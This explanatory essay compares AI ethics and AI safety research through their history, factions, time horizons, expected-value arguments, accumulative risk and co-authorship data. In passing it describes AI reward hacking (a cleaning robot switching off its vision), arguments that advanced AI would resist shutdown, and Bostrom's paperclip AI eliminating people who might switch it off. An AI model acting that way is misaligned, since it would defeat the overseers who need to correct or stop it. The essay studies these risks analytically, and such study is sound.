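# AI ethics and AI safety: how far work on fairness, labour and military AI overlaps with work on existential risk

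## Who works on AI ethics and who on AI safety, and where did they come from?

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm. People in AI ethics work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use. They might check, for example, whether a program that sorts job applications marks down women. People in AI safety try to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing catastrophe, and might check whether a model resists attempts to shut it down. Neither name has a fixed meaning. "AI safety" used to refer to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, as ITPro Today noted in *Doomsday to Utopia*, and a good deal of engineering research is still called AI safety in that sense.

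### Basic terms

Present harms are those AI already causes or is about to cause, such as discrimination, the exploitation of workers and civilian deaths in war. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In the classic picture, a machine far cleverer than people escapes their control in one decisive event. Later writers have described slower routes. Accumulative risk is existential risk that builds up through many smaller harms that weaken society. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them.

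The central aim of AI safety is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good. These can differ, since designers may intend something bad. The best-known subject in AI ethics is algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups and how to measure and correct unequal treatment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) says that when a system fails, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers tend to take a sociotechnical view, which treats the system together with the people, institutions and rules around it, and they look for old inequalities that the system repeats.

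Some ideas appear in both AI ethics and AI safety. One is the proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, as arrests do for crime. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model and how that produces its outputs, is related to the transparency that ethics researchers ask for, although they mostly want explanations that the people affected can understand. Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the share of collaborations that link people of the same group, and found it high.

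### AI safety: from superintelligence to machine learning

The worry that people might lose control of machines is about as old as AI research. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, traces it to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass human intellect. Baum recounts in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that early forecasts of human-level AI then failed and the field went through an "AI winter". Most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and only a minority kept working on general intelligence.

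Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of two writers who revived Good's concern. His 2008 essay on AI as a factor in global risk was still on the reading list of the 2020 research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum for "rationalists", people who try to think clearly and avoid cognitive biases. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that in the 2010s LessWrong was the place to take human-level AI seriously before the mainstream did.

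Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, treated the subject academically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book became a best-seller, bringing the subject to readers beyond the rationalist blogs, and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer. Bostrom argued that alignment research has to come first because the possible outcomes are so extreme, whether good or bad. Yudkowsky holds a somewhat different view, that any superintelligence people build with current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction.

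Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most cost-effective ways of doing good, supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety. It began with global poverty, and many of its members later moved to existential risk through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. If future people matter as much as people alive today, and there may be vastly more of them, then even a small reduction in the chance of extinction looks very cost-effective. Toby Ord worked on both causes. He founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge part of their income, and he worked at Bostrom's institute.

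These circles met mainstream AI research in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan for a long weekend without journalists. The institute's programme, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists the three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the organisers. Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke in the session on an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky sat on its panel. Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural networks behind present-day AI. The signatories asked in mild terms for research to make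 AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction, which probably helps to explain why such a wide range of people signed.

Two of the people in San Juan, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were also among the six authors of the paper that gave machine-learning researchers something to work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. They set out five problems with the help of an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

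- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish the job (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no more mess, and so scores well on the proxy while the room stays dirty (reward hacking).
- Its owners cannot check every decision about what to throw away, so it has to learn from occasional human answers (scalable oversight).
- It needs to experiment with mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
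- Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves somewhat from the older literature. They placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI under "Futurist Community", noted that neither had focused much on modern machine learning, and thought that researchers could usually discuss accidents more productively without extreme scenarios. They also said they strongly supported work on fairness, economics and policy, and they listed fairness among the related problems that they expected to connect usefully with their own.

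*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that AI safety descends partly from safety engineering, the discipline behind reliable aircraft and medicines. Most histories instead trace the field from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to the laboratories. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers rather than superintelligence. Their method favoured that result, because "robust" was one of their search terms and they left out LessWrong and similar forums, where much of the work in the tradition of Bostrom and Yudkowsky appears. Even so, the review makes it hard to treat AI safety as simply a branch of effective altruism.

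### Fairness, labour and weapons

The people who first worked on discrimination, job loss and military AI came from different professions and asked different questions, though writers often group these subjects as "near-term AI ethics".

Fairness research grew at the intersection of machine learning with law and social science. In 2014 a White House review of "big data" warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. That December Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, who studies the social and ethical side of machine learning, responded to the review's call for technical expertise against discrimination with *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a one-day workshop at the field's main conference, held in Montreal. It covered the use of machine learning in employment, healthcare, education and policing. The questions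 in the workshop's NeurIPS abstract included how a classifier can stay accurate without discriminatory bias and what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would be. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who reported on the day on her blog, mathbabe, recalled in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that when she left her job in 2011 to study such questions, nobody else, as far as she knew, was paying attention to them.

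Institutions followed quickly. In 2016 Barocas, Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker and three others wrote the first AI Now report, on the social and economic implications of AI. Crawford's publication list describes it as a submission to the White House. The next year Crawford and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. In February 2018 Barocas chaired the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, called ACM FAccT since 2020, at the university's law school. More than 450 people were expected, according to the conference's press release. Its two prizes went to a mathematical paper on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and a case study of a risk score that helps a Pennsylvania county screen calls about child abuse. The funders included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook, but not the main donors of effective altruism. The Conference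 on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) also met for the first time that month.

Economists came to AI through automation. In 2013 Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated how susceptible different occupations are to computerisation. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT followed with *The Second Machine Age* in 2014. They wanted to know which jobs would be automated first, what would happen to wages and who would share in the gains. Labour research was never wholly separate from AI safety, since Frey and Osborne's study came out of a programme that the Future of Humanity Institute ran with the Oxford Martin School. Social scientists who study work have added a different subject, the treatment of the people whose labour AI depends on. A well-known example is Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work*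 (2019), about the workers who label data and screen online content.

Military AI was a matter for arms control and for humanitarian law, which limits what armed forces may do in war. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for a treaty. Several of its members had come from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. They asked whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, and who answers for an unlawful killing. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which Amnesty International published, still uses legal terms. It calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", and appeals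 to humanitarian, human rights and international criminal law.

### The research priorities of 2015

For a short time, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) brought most of this work together in one document. It was the agenda that accompanied the open letter, and it drew on input from people who had attended the San Juan conference. On successive days there, the same audience had heard economists speak on jobs, lawyers and ethicists on military systems, and Bostrom on superintelligence.

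Russell and colleagues divided their agenda into short-term and long-term priorities. Their short-term questions included when various jobs will become automated, whether a basic income would help, and how policy might break the link between unemployment and unhappiness. They also included whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could define and enforce a ban, and whether such weapons might start wars by accident. The long-term priorities concerned systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks and might have reason to avoid being shut down.

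Verification, validity, security and control are technical headings in both halves of the agenda, while economics and law appear only in the first. The continuity that Russell and colleagues described was therefore mainly in the engineering problem of making a system do what its designers want, and they treated jobs and weapons as subjects for the near future. However, "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, recurs in the long-term half, where it refers to human control over very capable AI.

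Discrimination has no heading and appears only once, in a remark under labour forecasts that inequality from automation may fall along lines of race, class and gender. Hardt and Barocas had held their workshop three weeks before the San Juan meeting.

### Crawford's objection and Baum's two factions

On 25 June 2016, the same month that *Concrete Problems* appeared, The New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, an opinion article by Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft. It opens with Musk and Bostrom, whose warnings, she wrote, had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called this "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and pointed to sexism and racism in the algorithms that sort people. She observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, whereas for people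 who already face bias "the threats are here".

She gave an early and much-cited statement of the distraction argument, the claim that attention to extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. The argument returned in the public quarrel of 2023. In October 2016 Crawford made the case again to scientists, with Ryan Calo, a law professor. The abstract of their paper, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, states that fears about future AI distract researchers from the real risks of deployed systems. Calo had given the opening talk on law in San Juan less than two years earlier.

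Baum used "futurists" for people who want attention to go to radically transformative AI in the long term, and "presentists" for those who want it to go to existing and near-term AI. He quoted Crawford as a representative presentist, but his presentists are a much larger group than AI ethics. They include Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared worry about future AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and many others who found speculation about the far future unscientific or bad for their reputation. Some of them had no interest in the social effects of AI. Some futurists simply wanted to build a general intelligence. Others began from the moral claim that future lives count equally, which Baum thought was why the faction drew so many philosophers and cosmologists. He admitted that some experts accepted both the futurist and the presentist claims. In using these labels, Baum assumed that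 time horizon divides AI ethics from AI safety, which is open to question.

### The camps in 2026

Journalists have since described more than two groups. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) already described several within the technology industry, and an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site is titled *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. Several news organisations published new descriptions of the factions in September 2026, after a researcher had publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

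*The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide from the American public broadcaster NPR carried by Texas Public Radio, has six headings. Accelerationists and the "tech right" want faster development with little regulation. The populist right fears job losses and the power of technology companies. "Safetyists" warn of catastrophe and call for regulation, and effective altruists fund work on the same risks. AI ethics has its own heading, as does the view that AI is a normal technology, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts.

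The guide is rough in places. It says that safetyists do research and advocacy while effective altruists fund it, but then names Yudkowsky, a researcher and advocate, as a leading effective altruist. Its entry on AI ethics is more useful, because it puts biased hiring systems, exploited workers and autonomous weapons under one heading. A reporter, at least, now sees the three professions of a decade ago as a single camp. People outside both research communities have also begun to defend labour. Steve Bannon, once a strategist for President Trump, speaks for the populist right on job losses, and that month he appeared with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to demand restrictions on AI.

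Other classifications leave out AI ethics or don't clearly separate it from other positions. In an article published by The Standard of Hong Kong, the news agency AFP listed "doomers", accelerationists and a cautious middle, but no group for people mainly concerned with discrimination. In *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, The New York Times sorted people by whether they want to slow AI down, speed it up or do something in between. Signatories of the 2015 letter now hold very different positions. NPR lists Hinton with the safetyists, while AFP describes LeCun as a long-standing critic of their warnings. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who also signed, has become one of the industry's leading opponents of a slowdown.

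## Is the disagreement about time, or about something else?

Baum sorted researchers by whether they worry about the AI of today or of the far future. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that such labels conflate several disagreements. They noticed that writers changed the meaning of the words even within a single definition. Miles Brundage's guide to working in AI policy, for example, defined "near-term" issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but "long-term" issues by level of technology, as those that mostly arise once AI is much more advanced.

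### Four dimensions and four cases

Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed four scales instead of one. Capabilities run from present AI systems to much more advanced ones, and impacts run from immediate effects on society to effects far in the future. Certainty measures how well people understand a problem, and extremity measures how large the harm might be. Only capabilities and impacts concern time. Certainty and extremity are closer to motives, since some people choose a problem because they can study it properly and others because so much is at stake. The largest harms tend to be the most speculative, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this tension is a major reason for the divide between the two communities.

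Four cases land in quite different places on these scales:

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased credit score | Existing | Immediate, sometimes lasting for generations | High | Serious for the people refused, limited for humanity |
| Mass unemployment | Existing to much more advanced | Years to decades | Middling | Very large, though societies might recover |
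| An autonomous weapon | Existing | Immediate deaths, possible arms races later | High for single attacks, low for escalation | From one death to a major war |
| An AI that resists shutdown | Much more advanced, in the dangerous form | Permanent, if people lose control | Low | Up to extinction |

A bank's model might give low scores to reliable borrowers from one ethnic group. The technology exists, the harm begins when the bank refuses a loan, and an auditor with the right data can measure it. The effects can still last, because a family that cannot get a mortgage has less to leave to its children. Using "near-term" for both the technology and its effects makes it easy to overlook how long the effects might last. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices from current algorithms might have irreversible consequences for inequality. They did not describe how the consequences would become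 irreversible, and a few generations of unequal wealth fall far short of the permanent collapse that makes a risk existential.

Mass unemployment is in the middle on almost every scale. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead for problems like this one because of the "Collingridge dilemma". People can't predict a technology's effects while it is young, and once they see the effects it is often too late to change them. The article also warns that algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in far more extreme global inequality. Fairness and labour would then be parts of one problem that is neither near-term nor long-term.

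Prunkl and Whittlestone list autonomous weapons among the typical near-term issues. The technology already exists, but its possible harms vary in extremity, because similar weapons could kill one wrongly identified civilian or help to start a war.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who sympathises with both communities but has worked mostly on safety, gives the usual reason for expecting an AI to resist shutdown. He argues that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would try to avoid being switched off, whatever its goal and even if it had no fear of death. How bad this is depends on whether people can switch the system off anyway, which depends on its capabilities relative to theirs. The dangerous form of resistance is therefore a problem of more advanced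 AI.

The labels have misled people in real arguments. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, which he took to count against Bostrom's argument. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

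Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, had already called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that people with long-term concerns should pay attention to the present, because research directions, policies and collaborations that begin now could strongly affect later outcomes. They also thought people with short-term concerns could learn from the others' forecasting and contingency planning. These are good reasons for each side to read the other's work, but a funder with only one grant to give would need some other basis for choosing between them.

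### What is left of "long-term" when timelines are short

Häggström wants to drop the time labels and speak of ethics and safety, which in his view differ mostly in emphasis, mainly because forecasts have shortened. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published what he considers the most ambitious forecast of the period, with a median date for transformative AI about three decades away. In June 2024 Häggström wrote that estimates were often under ten years and that many leading experts thought the breakthrough might come this decade. The decade now has three or four years left, and some discrimination lawsuits take longer than that. Mass unemployment, usually labelled a "near-term" issue, might also arrive after the risks labelled "long-term".

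These forecasts call for some caution. Häggström noticed that the closer people are to San Francisco and Silicon Valley, the shorter their timelines. People at the AI companies there see the newest systems first, but their money and reputations also depend on fast progress.

Even if the forecasts are right, the time distinction doesn't entirely disappear. A biased credit score can harm someone today, whereas a loss of control is still a prediction, and a prediction about 2029 can be as uncertain as one about 2060. The remaining difference is therefore largely one of certainty. The harms also differ in how long they last, since extinction is irreversible. Neither difference depends on when very advanced AI arrives.

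Short timelines affect what people think is worth doing. They make alignment research more urgent for anyone who accepts the risk, but leave it less time to succeed. Häggström reported a growing feeling in AI safety that alignment work was no longer enough and that companies might have to slow down.

### Premises that change the ranking

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguished empirical disagreements, about the facts, from normative ones, about what matters morally. Either kind can lead two equally well-informed people to rank the same problems differently.

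The most obvious empirical question is how likely a catastrophe is. Häggström gives three reasons to take the possibility seriously: people can build a machine far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain power, they may do so fairly soon, and the machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare unless they take great care. Whittaker, the co-founder of AI Now, has dismissed the idea as a "ghost story". Others give more specific grounds for doubt. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 study of the reasoning behind opposed views of AI risk, records the arguments that people will build advanced AI step by step and add controls as they go, and that physical and infrastructural limits will slow down any AI that tries to improve itself.

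People who agree that existential risk is small may agree on little else. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued alongside LeCun that AI poses no existential threat. Häggström found the pairing awkward because he places LeCun with the accelerationists, who oppose the caution that people in AI ethics usually ask for.

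Someone may also accept that the risk is large and still prefer to work on credit scoring, if nothing done today would reduce that risk. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars was largely about this. He was asking how people could work productively on a problem so far from anything they knew. Häggström admits that no convincing plan for alignment exists. He takes this as a reason to do more, but a sceptic could take it as a sign that more money would be wasted.

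The first normative question is how much weight to give future people. Longtermists give them as much weight as people alive now, but others may feel a special obligation to the present generation.

People may also disagree because of their views about justice. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone who gives priority to the worst off in society is likely to choose global fairness or social justice, whatever they think about certainty and extremity. This doesn't follow automatically, because extinction would kill the worst off too, and death is worse than most of what they now suffer. The choice makes more sense if the person is concerned about wrongs that somebody is committing, such as a lender's discrimination, rather than about low welfare as such. They may deny that anyone can weigh justice for people already harmed against lives that a programme might save. Hinton, by contrast, ranks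 the harms. In a remark that Häggström quotes, he called takeover by a more intelligent AI the more serious threat to humanity, but added that people need to confront bias and discrimination "urgently".

New evidence could settle the dispute about likelihood, at least in principle. It could not settle how much a future person counts.

### A calculation without future people

A simple calculation shows how much of the case for AI safety remains without longtermism. About 8 billion people are alive today. If a programme of research and regulation cut the risk of extinction during their lifetimes by 0.01 percentage points, say from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent, it would save 800,000 of them in expectation (8 billion divided by 10,000). That is an average over all the ways the future might go. The programme would almost certainly make no difference, but it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving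 everybody.

This calculation counts only people already born. If a trillion people might live later and they count equally, the same programme saves another 100 million lives in expectation, but 800,000 is already a large number. Whether it is large enough depends on the cost. If the same money would certainly save a million people from malaria, malaria should come first when only people already born are counted.

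Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have done a fuller calculation, with costs, for the United States. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year programme against all three that would cost less than $400 billion, and they assume that it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

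- The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if such a catastrophe happens.
- With 330 million Americans, a cut of 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation puts on saving one life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

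About 80 per cent of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so their gain alone would exceed the programme's cost. Most of the money is for pandemics. AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion, and on the same assumptions that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points.

Häggström reaches a similar conclusion about public argument. He still thinks the longtermist case is sound, but finds it "unnecessarily roundabout" when listeners and their families may be in danger within years. He also worries that talk of people millions of years from now makes the problem sound less urgent, and suggests that AI safety researchers might get on better with AI ethics researchers if they said less about the far future.

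### Objections to the calculation

The probability has no firm basis. Shulman and Thornley concede that no catastrophe of this size has ever happened, so it can't be estimated from past frequency, and they call the AI estimates the most speculative of all. They start from Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over a century. He multiplied a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. They also cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was 5 per cent. Responses to an earlier survey had shifted implausibly when the organisers slightly reworded the questions.

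Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates only have to exceed some low value. This is a fair answer about the size of the risk, but their calculation depends on how much the programme would reduce that risk, which is the difference between two unknown probabilities. To support their figure for the reduction, they ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. Some safety work might achieve nothing, and some might add to the danger by making powerful systems easier to sell. How much such judgements should count is partly a question about standards of evidence.

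Another worry is that tiny probabilities can dominate any expected-value calculation. If 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk of extinction would save 10,000 lives in expectation, and so would rank above saving 9,000 people for certain. Almost any project could be justified this way if it claimed to make extinction slightly less likely. In a political version of this objection, Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would justify underground colonies and deep cuts to pensions and medical care in exchange for minuscule reductions in risk, a policy no democratic government could keep.

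The objection has much less force when only living people count. No programme can then save more than 8 billion people, so a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk is worth less than a hundredth of a life. A cut of one in 10,000 is also a familiar quantity, because economists who put a value on safety rules often work out what people would pay to cut their own risk of dying within a year by about that much. US agencies estimate this mainly from the extra wages people earn in risky jobs.

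The hardest objection to relying on such sums is that people's claims do not simply add up. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024), the philosopher Tomi Francis discusses a case with the same odds as the worked example and a thousandth of its population. There is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed, and a hundred Texans face certain death. A rescuer can either eliminate the risk or save the Texans.

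Full aggregation adds up all benefits and harms, so the rescuer should protect New York, since 800 expected lives are more than 100. If numbers never matter ("no aggregation"), the rescuer should presumably save the Texans. Many philosophers prefer partial aggregation, on which enough lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. The two standard ways of applying this view to risk both favour the Texans. The *ex ante* version is based on each person's own prospects, and a one-in-10,000 risk is too slight to set against certain death. The *ex post* version is based on what will actually happen to people, and probably no New Yorker will die.

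Francis nevertheless argues for saving the many. He imagines a lottery that is certain to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, and a rescuer who can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted, who otherwise faces certain death. Each New Yorker faces only a one-in-10,000 risk, so on the *ex ante* view the rescuer should save Ted. Francis thinks this can't be right, but he also rejects the *ex post* view because he believes it fails to respect people as separate individuals. He concludes that a small risk of death does count against a certain death. Curran (2025) finds scepticism about adding up people's claims more plausible, and argues that it conflicts with a main argument for longtermism, which depends on adding them up.

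AI differs from Francis's case in two ways. First, the people who suffer present harms would also die in an extinction, so preventing one protects them too. Second, a bank that refuses a borrower because of her race is wronging her, not merely failing to rescue her. The bank can't excuse this by pointing to 800,000 expected lives, any more than a thief can excuse theft by giving to charity, and it can stop discriminating without taking anything from alignment research.

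The two causes compete when a foundation allocates grants or a student chooses a career. Neither owes the borrower what the bank owes her, so the appeal to rights is weaker there. A government is in a harder position because it has to enforce her rights and protect everybody's lives.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

So far extinction and present harms have appeared as competing concerns. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) tries to connect them by arguing that some present harms could lead to existential catastrophe. She calls the classic picture of one abrupt catastrophe the decisive hypothesis, and illustrates it with Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI acquires more and more resources, removes anyone who might switch it off, and leaves no room for people. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms slowly build up until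 society is so fragile that some further event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, and mass surveillance has made people afraid to speak. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Weakened markets crash, riots break out, and distrust prevents governments from working together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system causes the collapse, and none has to be superintelligent.

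If Kasirzadeh is right, treating social and existential risks as separate subjects is unsound. She wants researchers to study how social harms compound as closely as they study the failures of a superintelligence. She recommends central oversight of advanced AI, together with a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

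Kasirzadeh's theory joins the two agendas more closely in some of the four cases than in others. Mass unemployment fits best, since it is one of the pressures in her scenario. Military AI appears mainly near the end, when desperate states fight without legal restraint. An AI that resists shutdown remains on the decisive path and still requires alignment research. The biased credit score fits least well. Discriminatory profiling is part of MISTER, but Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and a bank can mistreat a small minority for decades without making society any less stable. On her theory that would barely count as an existential risk, whereas most people in AI ethics consider it a serious wrong whatever it leads to. The theory therefore gives safety researchers a reason to care about some present harms, but a different reason from the one ethics researchers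 have.

Other writers have used her term without connecting the two subjects. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies "accumulative AI risk" to harms that develop through repeated everyday use of AI. It says these harms should receive sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do", which treats them as separate from existential risk rather than as a possible cause of it.

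Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can travel, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring, early-warning signs and computer simulations. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and until someone finds them, regulators can't tell which harms are building towards collapse.

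The contrast between sudden and slow is also less sharp than it seems. MISTER needs a sudden trigger, and the literature has included slow routes from early on. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out, Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included one in which evolution slowly erodes humanity's potential or core values. He added that near-term choices might determine whether humanity takes that path.

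In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, makes a more basic criticism of both Kasirzadeh's story and the gradual disempowerment scenario. He observes that the feedback in both only makes things worse. People in these scenarios hardly organise or fight back, which he thinks is implausible given history. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. He also expects the path to differ between countries. For example, the European Union may cope better with job losses than the United States because it has stronger social protections.

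The people in Kasirzadeh's scenario riot and resist surveillance but, as Jedlička points out, their resistance feeds the crisis each time. His examples are mixed evidence for a happier ending. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects that conflict over AI could itself be a major upheaval, perhaps before very advanced AI arrives. His criticism is therefore a reason to think a smooth slide into collapse less likely, but it doesn't show that the overall danger is smaller.

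## How separate are the two communities when measured?

The joint research Kasirzadeh wants would be easier if people in AI ethics and AI safety already worked together. Two teams have measured how separate the fields are. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what researchers write about the other field. Both teams found a wide gap, but part of it comes from how they sorted people and papers.

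### Who writes papers with whom

For a study published in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences cover general machine learning or language processing, and three, including FAccT and AIES, specialise in ethics or safety. They kept every paper that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on 225 papers whose field they already knew, the keywords matched most of the relevant papers but also about half of the irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model to screen each title and abstract and discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

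The keywords also determine each paper's label. A paper with only safety keywords is "pure safety", one with only ethics keywords is "pure ethics", and one with both is "mixed". Only 9.5 per cent of the papers are mixed, and the rest are split almost equally between the other two labels. Authors get their labels the same way, based on all their papers combined.

For their main results, Roytburg and Miller linked any two of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers who had written together. They found a homophily of 83.1 per cent, meaning about five in six links join people on the same side. If the two sides were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

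### Half of the authors are on neither side

Roytburg and Miller interpret the 83.1 per cent as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. By their own definitions, this can't be right. They class 27 per cent of the 4,564 authors as pure safety, 22 per cent as pure ethics and 51 per cent as mixed. A pure safety author has never published a paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has never published one with a safety keyword, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together. If only pure authors counted, homophily would be 100 per cent regardless of how much the two communities collaborated.

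The mixed authors must therefore be somewhere in the calculation. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated them, but they do report a homophily of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers, both lower than the overall figure. For every 100 links across the divide, these percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, are on the same side. This leaves no room for a third group, so they probably put each mixed author on the side that supplied more of that person's keywords.

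Homophily may measure whether researchers work with others who lean the same way. For example, a researcher with three papers on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and one on gender bias is a mixed author who leans towards safety. If she writes with someone who has a similar record, their link would count as a safety link, although both have published on ethics. Researchers can therefore work mostly with colleagues who share their leaning while half of them also do some work on the other side's subjects.

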